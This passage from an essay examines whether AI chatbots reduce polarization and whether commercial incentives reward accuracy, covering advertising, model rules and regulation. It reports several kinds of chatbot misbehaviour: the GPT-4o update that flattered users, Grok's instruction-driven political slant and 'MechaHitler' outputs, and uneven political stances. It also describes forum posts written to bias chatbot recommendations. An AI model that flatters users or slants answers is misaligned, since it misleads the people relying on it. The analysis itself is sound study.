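None of the effects described so far is a change in how people feel about the other party. A chatbot could move a Republican and a Democrat towards the same view of a tax without making them like each other more. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) studied polarization directly, with 1,983 people in its first survey and 1,627 in a later one. It reports that talking to a chatbot that defied expectations about its party reduced polarization. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, however, replacing political posts with ones that defied party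 stereotypes had no significant effect. A conversation may hold attention better than a post in a feed, which could explain the difference. But a chatbot designed to surprise people about the parties is quite unlike the ones most people use.

The effect of these conversations on national opinion depends on how many people have them. If one persuasive conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of that shift lasts a month, and one adult in twenty has such a conversation, average opinion would differ by 0.2 points a month later, which a survey could not detect. The result would be very different if half the public asked a chatbot about politics every week and all the popular chatbots leaned the same way. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or the first conversation might produce most of the effect. People might also hear opposing arguments from other chatbots or from friends.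 Experiments with a single session cannot show which of these would happen.

A longer trial could invite a random half of its participants to use an ordinary chatbot for news and politics for six months, with no instructions about what to ask. The researchers would compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, including those who tried the chatbot once and gave up, because dropping them would leave mostly people who liked its answers. The surveys would need separate questions about facts, opinions, trust in experts and feelings towards the other party. If knowledge improved only among people who were already well informed, chatbots would be making accurate information easier to get without reaching the people the conspiracy experiments were designed to help.

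## Whether AI companies have reason to reward accuracy

A six-month trial could measure only the chatbots available at the time. Companies can change a chatbot's training or instructions within days, so its longer-term effect on what people believe depends on what its maker gains from accurate answers.

Dan Williams, a British philosopher, argued in the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that AI companies gain a good deal from accuracy. Eric Levitz developed the argument in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). It has roughly four premises:

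1. Customers pay for correct answers. A law firm won't buy a model that gets case law wrong, however entertaining its mistakes are.
2. Accuracy carries over from work to politics, because it is hard to make a model careless about one subject without making it worse at others.
3. False or dangerous answers expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation.
4. Training a model to be accurate pulls its answers towards expert opinion.

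Social media companies have much weaker reasons to reward accuracy. Levitz points out that if a video claiming the Earth is flat holds more attention than a lecture on astrophysics, the platform earns more from the video. Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations fit the conclusion of this argument, but they can't show that commercial incentives caused the results.

According to Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on personal experience with chatbots. Williams expects an effect only "at the margin" and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism.

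Brady and Finkel think the argument leaves out where AI companies' money will come from. They write that social media companies wanted people to stay longer because advertisers paid for attention, and that polarization was an unintended by-product. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to push chatbots towards flattery in the same way.

### Mistakes that customers notice

The first premise is strong for legal research or computer code and weak for contested politics, where users often cannot tell which of two answers is better. A law firm finds out that a summary was wrong when the judge or the other side points it out, but someone who wrongly concludes that an election was stolen may never find out, and the mistake hardly affects them personally.

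Users can tell which answer they like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them on several signals and adjusting the model to produce more responses that score well. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

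The arithmetic resembles that of a ranked feed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the totals are 0.9 + 0.5w and 0.7 + 0.9w. The candid reply has the higher total only while w is below 0.5, so a larger weight makes the training favour flattery, even though nobody intended that.

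Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

This supports Brady and Finkel on the important point that a company can drift into flattery by measuring approval, even without advertising. The quick withdrawal supports Williams, since OpenAI evidently thought obvious flattery was bad for its product or reputation. But this flattery was easy to notice. A model that was only slightly too agreeable, and mainly about politics, would embarrass the company less and might stay in use for years.

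OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people tire of, much as surveys improve a feed, but it won't catch a false answer that someone remains happy with.

Users might reward more correction than companies assume. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrective information. However, people who say they want correction may not enjoy receiving it. The same article describes two experiments by Hruschka and Appel in which a chatbot challenged 1,035 Americans on deeply held political positions. A version that acknowledged their views, asked questions and listened reduced the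 extremity of their opinions and their dislike of opponents. If people also chose to return to such a chatbot, companies would have a commercial reason to build it. Researchers could test whether they would by offering people both kinds of chatbot for a few months.

### Two versions of Grok

Grok is a fairly direct counterexample to the second premise, that accuracy at work carries over to politics. Its developer, xAI, steers it partly through a system prompt, which is written instructions that the model receives with each user's question. The *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey organization under the successive prompts that xAI had used in 2025. According to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of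 the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So a few sentences of instruction can shift a chatbot's politics, but not very precisely.

Some of the changes followed complaints by the company's owner, Elon Musk. According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk promised to "fix that by morning" when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and its answer then changed to low fertility rates.

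xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions. On the same 41 questions it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Levitz grants that a company could in principle sell accuracy to businesses and ideological comfort to everyone else, but thinks it hard to do in practice. Adding a paragraph to one version and leaving it out of the other is not hard.

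Over the July holiday weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

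xAI apologized and removed the instructions, as the third premise would predict. But on 15 July, The Decoder reports, it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Fear of scandal seems to have limited how extreme Grok's answers could be without removing the slant. For a company whose customers like the slant, a reputation for it may even be an asset.

Musk did not get full control of Grok either. In January 2026 he claimed that Renée Good, a Minnesota woman killed by an immigration agent, had tried to run people over. When a user asked Grok whether the video supported this, Grok contradicted him. Levitz uses the episode to illustrate how chatbots converge on mainstream reporting. One reply is weak evidence for that, as he acknowledges, but it suggests that instructions only partly override what a model has learned.

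### Where the expert answers come from

The fourth premise depends on AI having good sources to learn from and search. Levitz worries that chatbots will undermine these sources by taking revenue from the news organizations that produce verified reports. People are also flooding online forums with product plugs to trick chatbots into recommending those products. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) predicts more of this, with people writing to be picked up by AI systems much as they now write to rank well in search engines.

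The supply argument about feeds would also apply to chatbots. An AI company has some reason to pay for good sources, but each would rather its rivals paid, because a well-reported story improves every company's answers once it is public. Companies could therefore have a real incentive to be accurate and still spend too little on reporting.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Brady and Finkel report that within six weeks the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $100 million. By the end of August the annual rate was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, the company said the ads were running in 89 countries and had attracted over 100,000 advertisers so far (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

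That is fast growth from a low base. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so advertising was earning less than a dollar a year per user. OpenAI lists advertising as a source of income alongside subscriptions, business products and charges to developers. If that mix holds, paying customers still have considerable influence over what the company builds. But it may not hold, because The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the expansion as an attempt to make advertising cover more of the costs of AI.

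OpenAI's terms address the fear that advertisers will buy favourable answers. The company labels the ads, keeps them separate from the chatbot's output and says they do not influence answers. It also tries to keep them out of sensitive or emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and uses a language model to select candidates.

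Brady and Finkel could accept all of this. They worry that a company paid for attention will gradually make design choices that keep people talking, even if advertisers never influence an answer.

The strength of that pressure depends on which conversations earn money. A feed can put an ad after any post, so an hour of angry politics earns about as much as an hour of anything else. ChatGPT's ads target people choosing software or planning a renovation. Flattering someone's political grievances would earn little directly, though it might make them more likely to come back when they want to buy something.

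Google's plans bring the two models closer together. In October 2026 it extended ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-like search, to ten more countries, and in the United States it also began placing them in follow-up questions (Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). A longer conversation is worth more to the company when each follow-up question is another chance to show an ad.

Brady and Finkel say that the business model matters, not the technology, and cite broadcast television as an earlier business that sold attention. But Levitz writes that in the 1960s, three networks drew about 90% of American evening news viewers. Each wanted the broadest possible audience, which discouraged unorthodox views. Advertising coincided with caution on network television and with outrage on social media, so it can't be the whole explanation.

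The important difference may be that every television viewer got the same programme, so a network that offended half the country would have lost half its audience. Like television in the 1960s, chatbots come from a few large suppliers, but each user gets a separate answer, as in a feed. A company's chatbot can be moderate with one person and partisan with the next, and neither will see what the other was told. If this is right, advertising combined with personalization is more worrying than advertising alone.

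Competition could also push companies towards engagement. *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, from Asimov's Addendum, uses evidence from a court case against Meta to describe how the company remade Instagram to compete with TikTok, until only 5% of what users saw came from friends. Meta had already been selling ads for years when TikTok's success at holding attention prompted the change. Levitz suggests a chatbot company that loses the market for business software might make a similar choice and maximize sycophancy.

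None of this shows that advertising has made chatbots less accurate so far. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions every month to accounts with and without ads that use the same underlying model. If the answers with ads became steadily more agreeable or invited more follow-up questions, Brady and Finkel's prediction would look right. If nothing had changed after two or three years of heavy advertising, the analogy with Facebook would look weak.

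### Honesty rules and what outsiders can check

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, the Model Spec, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means serving what people value and ordinarily treating their instructions as the clearest sign of it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness when the two conflict. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid flattery and even white lies, and on divisive political questions it should be balanced and reticent about its own opinions.

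As written, Anthropic's ordering gives less weight to a user's wish for agreement. The difference may be small in practice, because someone who asks a factual question usually wants a true answer, so being faithful to their intent requires honesty. The documents would differ more when a user plainly wants reassurance.

Neither document shows how a model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched the flattering GPT-4o. But a published rule lets outsiders identify a breach. For example, Timoneda found that Claude took a position on abortion almost only with strongly conservative users, which is hard to reconcile with a rule of even-handed reticence.

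| What someone might want to check | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Whether answers vary with the user's politics | A good deal, by testing with artificial users |
| Instructions given to the chatbot | Grok's, where xAI has published them |
| Weight on user approval in training | Only what a company chooses to disclose |
| Whether ads affect answers | Indirectly, by comparing accounts with and without ads |
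| Which conversations attract ads | Little |

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an incident in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. The company blamed an unauthorized change. Publication proved useful, because journalists could read the "politically incorrect" instruction in July. Yet xAI's own explanation of that month's failure was that old instructions had slipped in through other code, so a published prompt may not be everything that the model receives.

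According to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI's system writes the queries that ads are matched to, advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans for reports on individual prompts. This presumably protects users' privacy, which is a good reason for it, but it also means that advertisers can't help the public find out which conversations earn money. Independent researchers can still study the ads from the user's side. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost versions.

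### A few companies as judges

If the optimists are right and companies do reward accuracy, a handful of them would decide what counts as accurate for more people than any newspaper has ever reached. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, objects that this replaces the old media owners with new ones who have less interest in challenging the powerful. Levitz makes a similar point about mid-century television, whose reliance on official sources helped the American government wage a war under false pretences. If chatbots make experts' honest mistakes harder to notice, people could come to share a false picture of reality.

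As summarized in *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, Williams replies that users across the political spectrum need reliable information and that obvious bias hurts companies. He adds that chatbots only have to be better than the realistic alternative, a feed ranked by engagement. That standard is fair for someone choosing between X and ChatGPT, but less fair if chatbots also displace newspapers, libraries and arguments with well-informed friends. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that a complex network of human intermediaries may regulate information better than centralized AI does, and that relying on AI could damage that network.

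Several remedies would reduce the companies' power, with different drawbacks. If companies publish their rules and instructions, they still make the decisions, but those decisions become easier to criticize. Outside audits go further if the auditors can see training signals as well as answers and can publish without the company's permission, but neither remedy gives the public a say in the rules.

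Letting people choose their own ranker or adjust their chatbot gives them more of the decision, and OpenAI offered users more control as part of its response to the GPT-4o failure. But as with feeds that users design themselves, many people would choose answers that agree with them, and a shared, accurate source was supposed to solve that problem. A sensible compromise might let users choose the tone, subjects and length of answers while keeping factual standards the same for everyone. Someone would still have to set those standards, which is a reason to have several competing companies and independent auditors.

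### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections and public debate, and consider how their ranking systems contribute. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit, but the Act does not require feeds to be accurate.

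They must also offer at least one version of each ranking system that is not based on profiling (the use of data about the individual user). A chronological feed would qualify, but so would a single ranking by overall popularity. In the model by Germano and colleagues, a shared ranking of that kind still pushes up extreme posts if it gives enough weight to reactions. The version without profiling also does not have to be the default. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make this option easier to find and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed.

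The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Outsiders need data to audit a feed's ranking, but the decision did not find that X's ranking itself was unlawful. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok over sexualized images and widened an existing one to cover X's move to a Grok-based ranker. In February it told TikTok that, in its preliminary view, the app's design, including its highly personalized recommendations, was addictive and broke the Act.

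These duties are harder to apply to chatbots than to feeds. A chatbot might count as a search engine when it searches the web but not when it answers from the model alone. China took a different approach in 2026, when it finalized interim rules that require providers of "human-like" AI services to address emotional dependence and discourage addictive use, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. Such rules could limit flattery without requiring a regulator to decide which answers are true, though the Chinese government also controls what its chatbots may say about politics.

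American law mostly doesn't regulate adults' feeds. California's Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing feeds based on personal data to users they know are minors, unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let that rule stand but blocked a provision on displaying like counts. From January 2027, the rule is due to cover every user a platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

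A state that tried to make platforms rank by accuracy would probably have a harder time in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to include and how to order them as protected speech when they reflect the platform's own standards. The Court left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also protected. States may therefore have more room to restrict ranking by engagement than to dictate what replaces it.
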